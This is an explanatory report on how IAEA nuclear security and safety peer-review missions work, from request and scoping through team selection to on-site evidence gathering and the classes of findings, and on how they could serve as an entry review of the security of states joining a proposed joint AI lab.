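# IAEA nuclear security and safety peer-review missions as a model for vetting states that want to join a joint AI lab

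## IAEA peer-review missions and the case for copying them

A joint AI lab is a proposed institution in which several states would together develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of their time. Its members would share research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a thief would only need to get past the worst-protected member. Before admitting a new state, the existing members would want to know how well it guards its computers, buildings and staff. But few governments would let foreigners inspect those arrangements at will.

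A hypothetical example shows how much one weak member matters. Suppose each of ten members has an independent 2 percent risk of having the weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one member loses them is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If an eleventh state joins with a 20 percent risk, the chance rises to 1 − (0.98^10 × 0.80), or about 35 percent. Admitting that one state nearly doubles the risk for every member, and a theft cannot be reversed.

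The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs peer-review missions, in which experts from other states visit a country at its request, compare its practices with international guidance and give advice. One service, begun in 1996, reviews how states protect nuclear material against thieves and saboteurs. Another, begun in 2006, reviews how they regulate nuclear safety. A joint AI lab could try something similar with candidate states, those that have applied to join. This entry review would examine a candidate's AI security before the members decide on admission or access.

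### The IAEA, safety and security

The idea of an international nuclear agency goes back to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations (The Parliament Magazine, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). The IAEA was founded in 1957. It is an autonomous organization within the United Nations system and had 178 member states as of 2024 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Since its founding, it has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checked that civilian programs do not feed weapons programs. A 35-state Board of Governors oversees this work.

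The peer-review missions don't fit exactly into either job. They deal with both safety and security, which nuclear specialists treat as separate. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm when one happens, while security means preventing theft and sabotage. A cooling pump that fails because nobody maintained it is a safety problem, but one that an employee wrecks on purpose is a security problem. The two overlap in places. For example, security reviewers have recorded as a good practice a procedure that tells control-room staff how to shut down a reactor when an intruder enters its vital area. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) notes that member states want more guidance on where safety and security meet but still regard them as distinct.

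Theft of model weights is a security matter, so the closer match in subject for an entry review is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which reviews protection against theft and sabotage. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which reviews a state's safety law and safety regulator, is less similar but has a much larger public record, because the IAEA encourages hosts to publish IRRS reports and treats IPPAS reports as highly confidential.

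### Inspection and invitation

The IAEA is best known for its safeguards inspections, which are separate from its peer-review missions. In a safeguards inspection, the agency's own inspectors check, under a binding agreement, that nuclear material has not gone to weapons. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The agency completed five IPPAS missions in the twelve months to June 2025, according to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). A two-week mission is a bigger undertaking than a single verification, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they give an idea of how rare the invited missions are.

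A dispute between a state and the agency shows most clearly what a binding agreement changes. Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force in May 1974 (IAEA, 2026). In June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution stating that Iran had not cooperated fully, as the agreement required. The agreement did not keep inspectors in the country. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, the agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of non-proliferation (2026). Still, Iran had a written duty that the Board could hold it to, and although the IAEA cannot punish states itself, the Board could take the matter to the UN Security Council.

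A peer-review mission gives the IAEA no such power over the host state. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* states that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State." The agency helps on request, and a state does not break any agreement with the IAEA by never requesting a mission or by not acting on its advice.

States can have binding duties to protect nuclear material even though outside review of that protection is optional. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material binds its parties, which numbered 165 at the end of 2024, and a stricter amendment binds 137. IPPAS teams advise hosts on how to meet these obligations. Similarly, Euratom directives bind European Union member states, and IRRS missions help them comply. A joint AI lab could likewise set firm security duties in its founding agreement and carry out reviews by consent.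 Such reviews may not be believable, however, because a team without inspection rights cannot insist on seeing what the host would rather not show.

| | Safeguards inspection | IPPAS mission | IRRS mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Protection against theft and sabotage | Safety law and the safety regulator |
| Basis | Binding agreement | Host's request | Host's request |
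| Visitors | IAEA inspectors | Experts from several states, with IAEA staff | Experts from several states, with IAEA staff |
| Who receives the findings | The IAEA's Board, which can go to the UN Security Council | The host, in confidence | The host, which may publish them |

### Three decades of missions

IPPAS began in 1995, when the Board of Governors saw a need for a voluntary advisory service on physical protection. The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996 and the hundredth to Zambia in 2023, according to *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, an IAEA brochure marking the hundredth mission. By September 2023, 60 states had hosted at least one mission, so 40 of the hundred were return visits. Finland, for instance, hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022. Return visits are decent evidence that hosts find the advice useful, but much weaker evidence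 of how secure those hosts are.

There is no exact published total for 2026, but the IAEA's anniversary article, *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), puts the number of host states at "more than 60." The five missions completed between July 2024 and June 2025 bring the count of missions to at least 105. Sixty states are about a third of the IAEA's members, and a state that knows its protection is poor may well be among those that have never asked for a mission. An entry review would partly solve this problem, because a candidate that refused the review would not be allowed to join.

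IPPAS has widened in scope over the years. Early missions dealt with nuclear material and facilities. Reviewers first examined the security of radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, on a mission to Ghana in 2007, and the IAEA made this a regular part of the service in 2014. They first covered computer security on a mission to the United Kingdom in 2011. A full review module, one of the subject blocks that make up a mission's scope, followed in 2012. The computer module covers national rules, sensitive information and supply chains. At individual facilities, it also covers access controls and the design of computer defenses. A designer of an AI entry review would find this the most familiar part of the nuclear reviews.

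Countries with many secrets to protect have also taken part. From 26 February to 8 March 2024, the US Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, hosted a nine-person IPPAS team. The team visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, according to the IAEA (2024). This is somewhat encouraging for a joint AI lab, because a nuclear-armed state let foreign reviewers into one of its national laboratories. But the host can choose which modules an IPPAS mission covers, so the visit does not show that the United States would have opened any site the reviewers asked to see.

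According to the IAEA's web page *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, an IPPAS team compares the state's existing practices with international instruments and IAEA security guidance. Every mission reviews the state's laws and regulations. If the host wishes, the team also examines facilities, transport and computer security. It reaches its conclusions by consensus.

IRRS is newer and runs more missions. The IAEA created it in 2006 by merging several overlapping reviews of how states regulate nuclear and radiation safety. The IAEA's *IRRS home* web page counts 149 missions from 2006 to 2024, about eight a year. Missions have continued since then, including one to Lithuania from 18 to 29 May 2026. VATESI, the country's nuclear regulator, has already made the results public in *Report of the IRRS Mission to Lithuania Published* (2026).

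Jordan hosted another mission, which World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026) reported that November. Twelve experts from twelve countries, including Brazil, Finland and Pakistan, worked with three IAEA staff under a team leader from the Canadian regulator. They reviewed the government's responsibilities and the regulator's management, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency planning. The review had practical importance because Jordan runs a research reactor and is considering small power reactors. In the public summary, the team praised a "well-established regulatory framework" and listed seven areas of good performance, including Jordan's commitment to international peer review. It also listed four areas for improvement, including the "consistency and effectiveness of core regulatory functions." An outsider cannot tell from that phrase whether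 the team found untidy paperwork or a failure to carry out inspections. The full report was due to reach the Jordanian government about three months later.

The IAEA runs other, similar reviews. Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) examine how power plants are run. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026) describes a 16-day OSART review of a South Korean reactor. INSARR missions cover research reactors, including the small Philippine training reactor described in World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees enhanced safety at Philippine research reactor*. For security, INSServ advises on nuclear and other radioactive material out of regulatory control.

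### The joint AI lab and its entry problem

Several writers have proposed that states build advanced AI together. Wasil and colleagues cite Ho and co-authors (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) and Cass-Beggs and co-authors (2024) as describing a joint project centered on safety. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow as results came in and later absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

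Belfield argues for a joint project on grounds of cost and control. If trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. A joint project could also bring the largest training runs together at a few heavily protected sites, and Belfield argues that it could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than rival projects led by single companies or states. But the project would be secure only if its members were. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a capable state is harder still, and a joint lab would be an obvious target for one.

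As of December 2026 the joint lab appears to be still a proposal, and there appears to be no working entry review of this kind with results to study. The nearest equivalent in Belfield's paper is a separate International AI Agency, which would certify national systems of AI regulation. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield models this agency on the IAEA, an analogy that has its critics, and draws more on the IAEA's inspections than on its advisory work. But the idea that a state will accept a good deal of scrutiny to get something it badly wants also applies to an entry review. Members of a joint lab could, for example, ask a candidate to let them read the review team's report. The IAEA has nothing comparable to lab membership to offer the states that host its missions.

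The IAEA already presents its missions as evidence about the host state as well as private advice to it. On its IRRS page, the IAEA calls a mission "an adequate indicator" of how well a country's safety oversight works, and in its anniversary article it describes hosting an IPPAS mission as a way for a state to demonstrate its commitment. These claims have some merit, because experienced foreigners have spent two weeks comparing the host with a common standard, which is better evidence than a government's word.

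But hosts also value the missions for their confidentiality. In a statement printed in the IAEA's brochure, Petteri Tiippana, head of the Finnish nuclear regulator, called the chance to exchange security information with foreign experts in confidence a key benefit that states cannot get elsewhere. An entry review would make it harder to be that frank. A nuclear host that admits to a weak fence gets advice on fixing it, but a candidate state that admits to a badly guarded data center might lose its place in the lab, and its officials would know this before the first interview. It is unclear whether advice given to a willing host can also serve as evidence for other states deciding whether to trust that host with their secrets.

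## Requesting a mission, setting its scope and choosing the team

Before any foreign expert arrives, the host state decides when to request a peer-review mission, which subjects to open to review, whom the team can interview and, to a large extent, who the reviewers are. The host has this much say because the sites are dangerous, much of the information is secret, and the host asked for the visit. But it can also use each choice to get a milder report than it deserves, so anyone who relies on a mission's results should look at how the preparation went.

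The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) set the rules for security reviews, and its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set the rules for safety reviews. The agency's IRRS web page gives the main steps of a safety review. An IRRS mission takes much longer to prepare than an IPPAS mission, mostly because the host has to assess itself first.

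| Step | IPPAS | IRRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal request | Nine to twelve months before the end of the whole process | Two to three years before the mission |
| Self-assessment | Optional | Expected; usually takes more than nine months |
| Preparatory meeting | Three to four months before the mission | Six to nine months before the mission |
| Documents reach the IAEA | At least one month before the mission | Two months before the mission |
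| Host's say over the team | Approves every member | The IAEA consults it about conflicts of interest |
| Mission | Usually ten working days | 9 to 15 days |

### The request

A state considering an IPPAS mission can first ask for a workshop, or for a meeting between an IAEA representative and all the authorities that might take part. If it decides to go ahead, a senior official writes to the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security through the country's diplomatic mission to the agency. The IAEA supplies a two-paragraph sample letter that asks for a mission "at the earliest opportunity" and names a contact person. The agency then appoints a technical officer, a staff member who coordinates the preparation and later travels with the team. The process usually takes nine to twelve months from the request to the final report.

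A state sends its request for an IRRS mission to the head of the IAEA's safety and security department two to three years before the mission. The IAEA encourages states to request the follow-up mission at the same time, so a host can commit to a second visit before it knows what the first will find. If the agency believes that a state would benefit from a review, it may also send that state a draft proposal without waiting for a request, and recommend that it consider a mission.

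The host therefore controls the timing. The long notice can help, because a regulator that expects foreign reviewers in two years has a reason to fix its problems now, and the fixes are real even if the visit prompted them. But a host can also use the time to make its system look better than it is. One warning sign is a batch of new procedures dated a few weeks before the visit, with no new staff or money to carry them out. Another is a host that keeps postponing the mission, especially after an incident or a change of management at a site.

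### Modules and exclusions

The IAEA builds both IPPAS and IRRS missions from modules. An IPPAS host chooses which modules to include, while an IRRS mission covers nearly all of them by default and the host must justify leaving any out.

| Review | Module | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPPAS | 1 | National security regime for nuclear material and nuclear facilities |
| IPPAS | 2 | Nuclear facilities |
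| IPPAS | 3 | Transport |
| IPPAS | 4 | Radioactive material, with its facilities and activities |
| IPPAS | 5 | Information and computer security |
| IRRS | 1–4 | National framework for safety, which every country needs whatever it regulates |
| IRRS | 5 | Authorization (licensing) |
| IRRS | 6 | Review and assessment |
| IRRS | 7 | Inspection |
| IRRS | 8 | Enforcement |
| IRRS | 9 | Regulations and guides |
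| IRRS | 10 | Emergency preparedness and response |
| IRRS | 11 (optional) | Interface with nuclear security |
| IRRS | 12 (optional) | Safety infrastructure for a country starting a nuclear power program |

The IAEA recommends starting IPPAS with the national review, as the Stanley Center's *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019) also notes. It also gives examples of sensible module combinations. A country that uses radioactive sources only in medicine, mining and farming might want modules 4 and 5. A country about to start a nuclear energy program might want module 1, and one that already has reactors or fuel plants might want all five. However, the rules on scope do not require a host to explain why it left a module out.

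The host and the IAEA also agree on the sites. Under the guidelines, the team should visit "one or several facilities" or watch material in transport, so visiting one site is enough, even in a country with a dozen. The host's choice of sites affects how much outsiders can trust the result.

Suppose a country with four power reactors and several hundred radioactive sources in hospitals asks only for module 4, which is self-contained and covers the national rules, facilities and transport for radioactive material. The team could do a thorough review by reading the relevant laws and visiting some hospitals, without visiting a reactor. The government could then truthfully announce that it had hosted an IPPAS mission. Outsiders would notice that the reactors had been left out only if they knew both what the country owns and which modules it chose. Such an omission is more worrying when it persists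 over several missions than when it occurs in the first, because a new host may reasonably want to start small.

The IAEA defines a full-scope IRRS mission as one that covers modules 1 to 10 and policy issues, which are broader questions that the host and the team discuss as colleagues. The host identifies these questions, though the IAEA may also propose some. A state that wants to leave out particular agencies, facilities, activities or exposure situations (circumstances in which people receive radiation) should justify this, and the review then becomes a "limited-scope" mission. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), since superseded, already described a mission as addressing all relevant areas, facilities and activities that the state regulates.

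The label is useful because a count of missions alone can suggest that the IAEA has reviewed more of a country's regulatory system than it has. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an 11-day IRRS mission to the United Kingdom, which covered 15 regulatory bodies, was the country's fourth since 2006 but its first full-scope one.

The duty to justify an exclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA's web page gives no test of a good reason. Some reasons are plainly sound, such as another review having covered the same agency last year, but secrecy is harder to judge. One rough test is whether the reason would also rule out something the host included. If a government shows the team one highly secret site but cites secrecy to exclude another, secrecy is probably not the only reason.

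The IRRS default seems clearly better for an entry review. A candidate state would have to name anything it wanted to exclude, and the members could decide whether to accept the omission.

### A sixth module and the age of the guidelines

In September 2023 the IAEA announced that it was developing a sixth IPPAS module, on nuclear material accounting and control. This means recording and measuring material so that a facility knows how much it has and notices when some goes missing. It helps security because an employee who steals a little at a time may never set off an alarm at the fence. As of 28 May 2025, the IAEA offered five modules and described the sixth as still under development.

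The IAEA's published plans from July 2025 did not mention a new edition of the 2014 IPPAS guidelines. In that year's review, the agency planned to finish and publish separate self-assessment guidelines for IPPAS, and to begin revising the guidelines for INSServ, its review of material out of regulatory control. A state preparing a request should ask the agency which documents and modules now apply.

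The standards behind the reviews are changing as well. In December 2024 a committee of member states agreed to start revising four top-level security publications, including the recommendations on protecting nuclear material and facilities that IPPAS teams use as a main reference. The IAEA held eight expert meetings on the revision between February and June 2025, two for each publication. The revision could make hosts harder to compare, because two states with the same fences and rules might get different findings if one had its mission before the revision and the other after. A joint AI lab would face this problem much sooner if it updated its security standard every year and admitted members one at a time.

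### The self-assessment

Before an IRRS mission, the host compares its own laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. The agency provides a method and software for this called SARIS, short for Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety. The IAEA describes five phases:

1. **Preparation.** The host sets up a national team and divides the work, which may involve several organizations. It can ask the IAEA to run a workshop on the method.
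2. **Answering.** The team works through a set of questions for each module, with further sets for each kind of facility, activity and exposure situation. It attaches documents as evidence for its answers.
3. **Analysis.** The team compares the answers with the safety requirements, draws conclusions and writes recommendations to its own government. The IAEA encourages it to list strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.
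4. **Action plan.** The host turns the recommendations into an initial list of actions.
5. **Implementation and follow-up.** The host explains the results and the plan to the staff of the organizations concerned, carries out the plan and checks progress against indicators.

The host should complete the first four phases well before the mission, because the visiting team works from the resulting report. Module 12, for countries starting a nuclear power program, uses a similar method called IRIS in the same software. Under an agreement with the European Commission that ran from 2016 to 2020, the IAEA reduced the number of questions in the questionnaires and rearranged them to match the modules.

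According to the IAEA, member states see the self-assessment as a timely opportunity to measure their practices against the standards. It is arguably the most useful part of the process for the host. It lasts more than nine months, while the visitors stay for 15 days at most. The people doing it speak the language, know where the records are and can read files that foreigners will not see. They also have to get several agencies to agree on who is responsible for what, which can expose gaps before anyone has looked at a site. The host finishes with its own plan, which officials are probably more willing to carry out than one written abroad.

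For IPPAS, the self-assessment is optional. The IAEA suggests that host officials prepare answers to the specimen questions printed with each module, and says that a host may also assess itself against its international obligations and the agency's recommendations. The agency expects this to raise awareness of security and develop staff. The IAEA reports that since June 2025 states have also been able to fill in a general online questionnaire about their nuclear security needs. The questionnaire is a planning tool, and states can use it without hosting a mission.

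The drawback of a self-assessment is that the host writes the account from which the reviewers start. They have about two weeks, and they will spend much of that time on the problems the host has already listed. They should be suspicious of a report that finds no serious weakness, or one in which every weakness needs more money from abroad. They should also check the attachments, because an answer backed only by a written policy is much weaker evidence than one backed by inspection records or the results of an exercise.

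The best check is to compare the host's list of weaknesses with the team's, which is possible only after the visit. If outsiders find several serious problems in two weeks that the host did not report after nine months, the host either did not look properly or found them and kept quiet. Either would be a bad sign in a candidate for a joint AI lab. A long list of faults that the candidate reported itself would be fairly reassuring by comparison, and members would have to take care not to punish the candidate for it.

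### The preparatory meeting and the advance documents

The IPPAS technical officer first meets colleagues from elsewhere in the IAEA to go over what the agency already knows about the host. Three to four months before the mission, the technical officer and the team leader then travel to the host country to meet the authorities and site representatives. According to the IAEA, they settle the scope, the topics on which the host particularly wants advice, the team's makeup, the handling of confidential notes and the detailed schedule. The two sides exchange a written record of the meeting.

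The IRRS version takes place six to nine months before the mission and also covers the progress of the self-assessment. It ends with terms of reference, which set out the milestones and what the host and the agency have each committed to do. This document would be one of the first things to ask for when judging a mission, because it fixes the agreed scope before either side knows the findings.

At the IPPAS meeting, the two sides also identify and schedule everyone the team will interview. Scheduling early helps because guards work shifts and senior officials travel, but it also means that interviewees have months to prepare and their managers know who will speak to the foreign reviewers. The list should not consist only of managers, because night-shift guards and the technicians who look after the alarm system often know things their managers don't. Reviewers should also be wary if the host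 replaces an interviewee at the last minute, or if presentations fill so much of the schedule that there is no time to follow up on an answer.

The written material for an IPPAS mission should reach the IAEA at least a month before the mission starts. It includes an overview of the country's security regime, its laws and regulations, the structure and staffing of the responsible authority, and its licensing, inspection and enforcement practices. It gives only general, public information about the sites. The host government decides whether to share anything sensitive, and does so only once the team is in the country.

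Two months before the mission, an IRRS team receives the full self-assessment, including the answers, conclusions and action plan, along with a summary of each module and other relevant documents. Each reviewer then studies the part of the system they are responsible for, and the team meets the day before the mission opens to discuss their first conclusions.

Both services work in English, and an IPPAS host has to translate the documents and provide interpreters where necessary. This is a burden for a smaller country. It also gives the host some influence over the review, because reviewers who cannot read the original depend on the host's choice of words, and an interpreter employed by the host may soften an awkward answer without anyone noticing. One late translation shows little, since such delays are common in international projects. There is more reason for concern if the host sends only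 a summary of a document that the two sides had agreed to include in full. Having a team member who reads the host's language would be a simple safeguard.

### Choosing the reviewers

For an IPPAS mission, the IAEA picks a team leader from a member state, with the host's consent. The leader should have very broad experience in nuclear security and preferably have served on an earlier team. The agency then selects the experts in consultation with the leader. It sends the host short résumés and issues official invitations only after the host confirms the names. Requests for experts go through official channels, usually the diplomatic missions of their countries.

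The mix of skills depends on the modules. The IAEA's list includes nuclear law, regulation, physical protection, material accounting, response forces, computer security and transport. The agency also tries to include people from countries with different approaches to regulation. A technical writer may join at the end of the first week to help with the report. Every expert signs a confidentiality form, and the host may also ask for a declaration of its own. Under the guidelines, all team members count as equally trustworthy during the mission, which would seem to rule out showing a sensitive room to an ally's expert while the others wait outside.

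IRRS teams are larger, typically 12 to 21 experts. The leader is a senior regulator with extensive experience as an IRRS reviewer. At least half of the reviewers should have taken part in an earlier mission, either on the visiting team or as the host's counterparts. The rest are newcomers, ideally with IAEA training. The IAEA recruits the reviewers "in consultation with the Host Country to avoid any conflict of interests."

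The IRRS web page does not define conflicts of interest. Examples would include a reviewer who used to advise the host's regulator, or one whose employer hopes to win a contract there. It makes sense to consult the host, which should know about such ties. But the host has very little reason to report a reviewer who might be too friendly, as opposed to one who might be hostile, so a joint AI lab would need to check for overly friendly reviewers itself.

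The IPPAS rule goes further than consultation by requiring the host's formal approval of the final team. The service probably couldn't work otherwise, because no government will let a foreign expert study the guards at a reactor if it suspects them of working for an intelligence service, and it may be unable to explain the suspicion without revealing how it knows. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but a pattern of refusals is stronger evidence, particularly if the host turns down every computer security specialist or accepts only people from close allies.

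Reviewers may also go easy on a host whose experts will soon review them. The IAEA does not appear to publish the names that hosts turn down, so outsiders cannot check for such patterns in past missions. In an entry review, the members could keep a confidential list of proposed reviewers, refusals and any reasons given.

### Too few reviewers, and who pays

The IAEA calls putting together a competent IRRS team "a continuous challenge" because it needs so many leaders and experts every year. It runs about eight missions a year on average, each with 12 to 21 experts, so it has to fill 96 to 168 places annually. Its own rule is that at least half of these, or 48 to 84, should go to people with IRRS experience. Three training courses for new reviewers have added 120 people to its pool of experts, about enough to staff one year of missions if all of them agreed to serve.

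IPPAS runs fewer missions. The IAEA conducted six in 2024, bringing the total since 1996 to 108 missions in 63 states. But each expert has to set aside about three weeks for preparation, the visit and the report, and most have demanding jobs at home. By 2014, a little over 140 experts from 34 countries had taken part in the first 63 missions. If those teams averaged six experts each, the average expert served between two and three times. Repeated service improves the reviews, but it also means a fairly small group of people who know one another does much of the work.

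The shortage strengthens the host's position. If a host turns down a specialist a few months before the visit, the IAEA may have trouble finding another with the same skills who is free on those dates, and may have to choose between a weaker team and a delay. Setting a deadline for objections and naming a substitute for each specialist from the start would help.

The IAEA does not appear to publish the cost of a single mission. Its nuclear security work depends heavily on the Nuclear Security Fund, to which 21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental donors contributed in 2024. The fund's budget that year was €28 million, and the IAEA spent more than that. The money also pays for training, equipment and other assistance, so the total is a poor guide to the price of a review. The European Union has co-funded IRRS missions to its member states under a series of agreements since 2011.

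Hosts pay part of the cost. An IPPAS host provides transport within the country, interpreters, translations and a private meeting room. The largest expense is probably staff time, especially for an IRRS host, whose experts may spend most of a year on the self-assessment while still doing their usual licensing and inspection work.

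## Gathering evidence and writing the findings

Once the reviewers arrive, they have about two weeks to learn how the host's system works, agree on its weaknesses and write most of the report. They show the host a draft before they go home.

### The two weeks on site

An IPPAS mission begins with a private team briefing of a few hours to a day. The technical officer and the team leader go over the scope, schedule, each person's role and the confidentiality rules. IRRS reviewers also get refresher training. At the opening meeting, the host presents its nuclear program and the sites to be visited, and both sides confirm the schedule.

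The team gathers evidence from documents, interviews and direct observation. The reviewers have already read the country's laws, and now they can ask for more revealing papers, such as exercise reports and records of people the guards turned away. The IAEA calls the interviews "possibly the most important part of the IPPAS mission." They let reviewers hear individual opinions, clear up points in the documents and check what they saw on site. The agency wants an open discussion and warns reviewers not to treat interviews as interrogations.

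The IAEA also tells reviewers not to use its sample questions as a yes/no checklist. This is sensible, because almost any host can say yes when asked whether it has a maintenance program. Reviewers will usually learn more by asking a technician what happened the last time a camera failed.

The team observes the site directly by walking through it with the operator. If the host agrees, reviewers may also watch guards use their equipment, staff practice an emergency plan or the national regulator carry out an inspection. This takes time because a power plant can have up to eight reactors and several thousand employees, and radiation controls slow visitors down.

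An IPPAS team may have to spread itself thinly. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a nine-person team in Switzerland covered all five IPPAS modules in 12 days, visiting two nuclear power plants, a store for spent fuel and radioactive waste, a university hospital and a materials-testing company. It also reported that a nine-person team spent 11 days in the United States in 2024 reviewing only the national system and a single facility. If nine people each work ten days and divide their time evenly over five modules, they have 18 person-days per module, including travel, meetings and writing.

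The team leader holds a meeting every working day where members report what they have found and any remaining concerns. If something is unclear, the team can ask for more documents or interviews. Each expert writes technical notes on an assigned area, including any proposed findings, and the rest of the team reviews the notes. The leader then guides the team to a consensus.

Consensus helps catch errors and stops one reviewer from treating their own country's habits as an international rule. But it can weaken a finding when only one team member understands the subject, as may happen with computer security. The IPPAS guidelines do not appear to provide for a dissenting opinion in the report.

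The experts handle their field notes under the host's secrecy rules. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all sensitive information and either destroys it or returns it to the host. This protects the host, but the IAEA may no longer have the evidence behind a finding if someone later disputes it.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

Both services sort their findings into three classes, and each class has its own basis.

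| Finding | IPPAS | IRRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Advice on improvements that the host should make. It must rest on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its 2005 amendment, the security provisions of the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, or the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals or Nuclear Security Recommendations. | An item of direct relevance to safety, with a basis in the IAEA's Safety Requirements. |
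| Suggestion | A proposal that adds to a recommendation or stands alone, and points to a useful expansion of a program or a better way of working. It rests on international good practice or on the IAEA's implementing and technical guides. | An improvement that is not essential for meeting the Safety Requirements but may make the national system more effective, judged against the IAEA's Safety Guides. |
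| Good practice | An outstanding arrangement, program or performance that goes beyond current international obligations and IAEA recommendations, and that other states could use as a model. | An outstanding arrangement, program or performance, superior to what reviewers generally see elsewhere. |

A mission's recommendation is advice to one host state, unlike the IAEA's Nuclear Security Recommendations, which are publications addressed to all states. IRRS teams also use the label "good performance" for notable work that does not fully meet the test for a good practice.

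In the foreword to its guidelines, the IAEA says that recommendations deal with matters that could directly affect nuclear security, while suggestions might help only indirectly. The formal definitions instead classify a finding by the document that supports it, so the class may not reflect how dangerous a weakness is if only a technical guide covers it.

Suppose reviewers find that every contractor at a site knows the password to the alarm computers. If they cite only a technical guide on passwords, the finding is a suggestion. If they instead cite the Nuclear Security Recommendations, under which computers used for physical protection should be protected against compromise, it could be a recommendation. Two competent teams might therefore classify the same weakness differently, so the number of recommendations a host receives is a poor measure of how secure it is.

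### One finding from standard to wording

The following finding is an invented example based on a real standard. The IAEA recommends that operators run exercises at least once a year to test how well they protect Category I nuclear material, which needs the strongest protection against theft. An example is a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attack team tries to get past the guards.

A site with Category I material has a written plan to hold an exercise every year. The reviewer asks for the reports of the last three exercises and receives two, the newer of which is 26 months old. In an interview, the guard commander explains that managers canceled the next exercise because the police unit that would help repel an attack was busy. The regulator's inspection file does not mention the cancellation.

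The reviewer writes a technical note comparing these facts with the standard. At the daily meeting, a colleague points out that a new exercise without the police would solve only part of the problem, because the IAEA also recommends that operators and response forces cooperate fully in such tests. The team agrees on this wording: "The operator and the police response unit should hold a force-on-force exercise at least once a year and report significant deficiencies to the regulator."

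This is a recommendation because it is based on the Nuclear Security Recommendations. It also meets the IAEA's demand that such advice be "specific, realistic and designed to result in tangible improvements," since it states who should do what, and how often. If the site had held its exercise every year but always in daylight, the team might have suggested a night exercise, based on good practice elsewhere. The team might have recorded a good practice if the site had run frequent unannounced exercises and taught the lessons to every other site in the country.

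IRRS findings often concern rules, procedures and staff. In 38 missions from 2018 to 2022 that the IAEA analyzed, the areas that drew the most recommendations and suggestions included radiation safety regulations, the licensing process, and the regulator's staffing and competence, management system and inspection procedures. This is partly because an IRRS mission reviews a regulator, whose work consists largely of such things. But it is also much easier for visitors to establish in two weeks that a regulation is missing than that an inspector overlooks faults.

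### Checking a process and testing a defense

In its guidelines, the IAEA describes an IPPAS mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards." The team does not decide whether an operator has complied with its license or take over the work of the national regulator. But under the guidelines, the team "can and should be judgmental" when it compares the host with international standards.

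A more serious limit is that the team may be unable to tell whether the protection would work. The IAEA acknowledges that reviewers may lack the time or the sensitive information to assess this. Such information includes the design basis threat (the state's description of the attackers its facilities must be able to withstand), how long each barrier would delay an intruder, and how quickly armed guards would arrive. The team instead reviews how the host evaluates its own protection. The Stanley Center likewise says the reviews focus on the national regulatory system and the processes that determine its effectiveness.

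A hypothetical attack shows what this can leave out. A sensor detects intruders at the fence, and the remaining doors and walls delay them for six minutes. The guards need eight minutes to arrive, so the intruders reach the material two minutes before anyone can stop them. The sensor, doors, walls and guards all perform as designed. A review team that did not have both times could examine each of them, find nothing wrong and miss the failure.

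Even the times mean little without the design basis threat, the description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. A door that holds for six minutes against two people with hand tools might hold for thirty seconds against a group with explosives. According to the IAEA, however, reviewers do not need details of the threat to establish that the state addresses it through a systematic process. They can ask who wrote the description, which intelligence agencies contributed and when the government last revised it, though a state could answer these questions well and still have badly underestimated its attackers.

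The facility module asks reviewers to consider whether the system functions as designed and whether it appears adequate against the threat, as far as the available information allows. Reviewers answer with a qualitative expert judgment, whereas a quantitative evaluation would estimate the chance of success at each step and combine them. For example, suppose the sensors detect an intruder 90 percent of the time, staff recognize a real alarm 90 percent of the time, guards arrive in time in 80 percent of cases, and they win 80 percent of the fights. A reviewer might well judge each step fairly good, but if these chances are independent, the whole defense works in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 52 percent, of attacks.

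A mission usually comes closest to measuring effectiveness when it reviews the host's own tests. Under the guidelines, reviewers find out whether the operator has assessed its vulnerabilities and fixed what it found. They ask when recent exercises took place, what scenarios they used, and whether all the guards and response forces took part. They also check whether the operator tests single components, groups of components and the whole system, and whether it has enough money and staff to do so.

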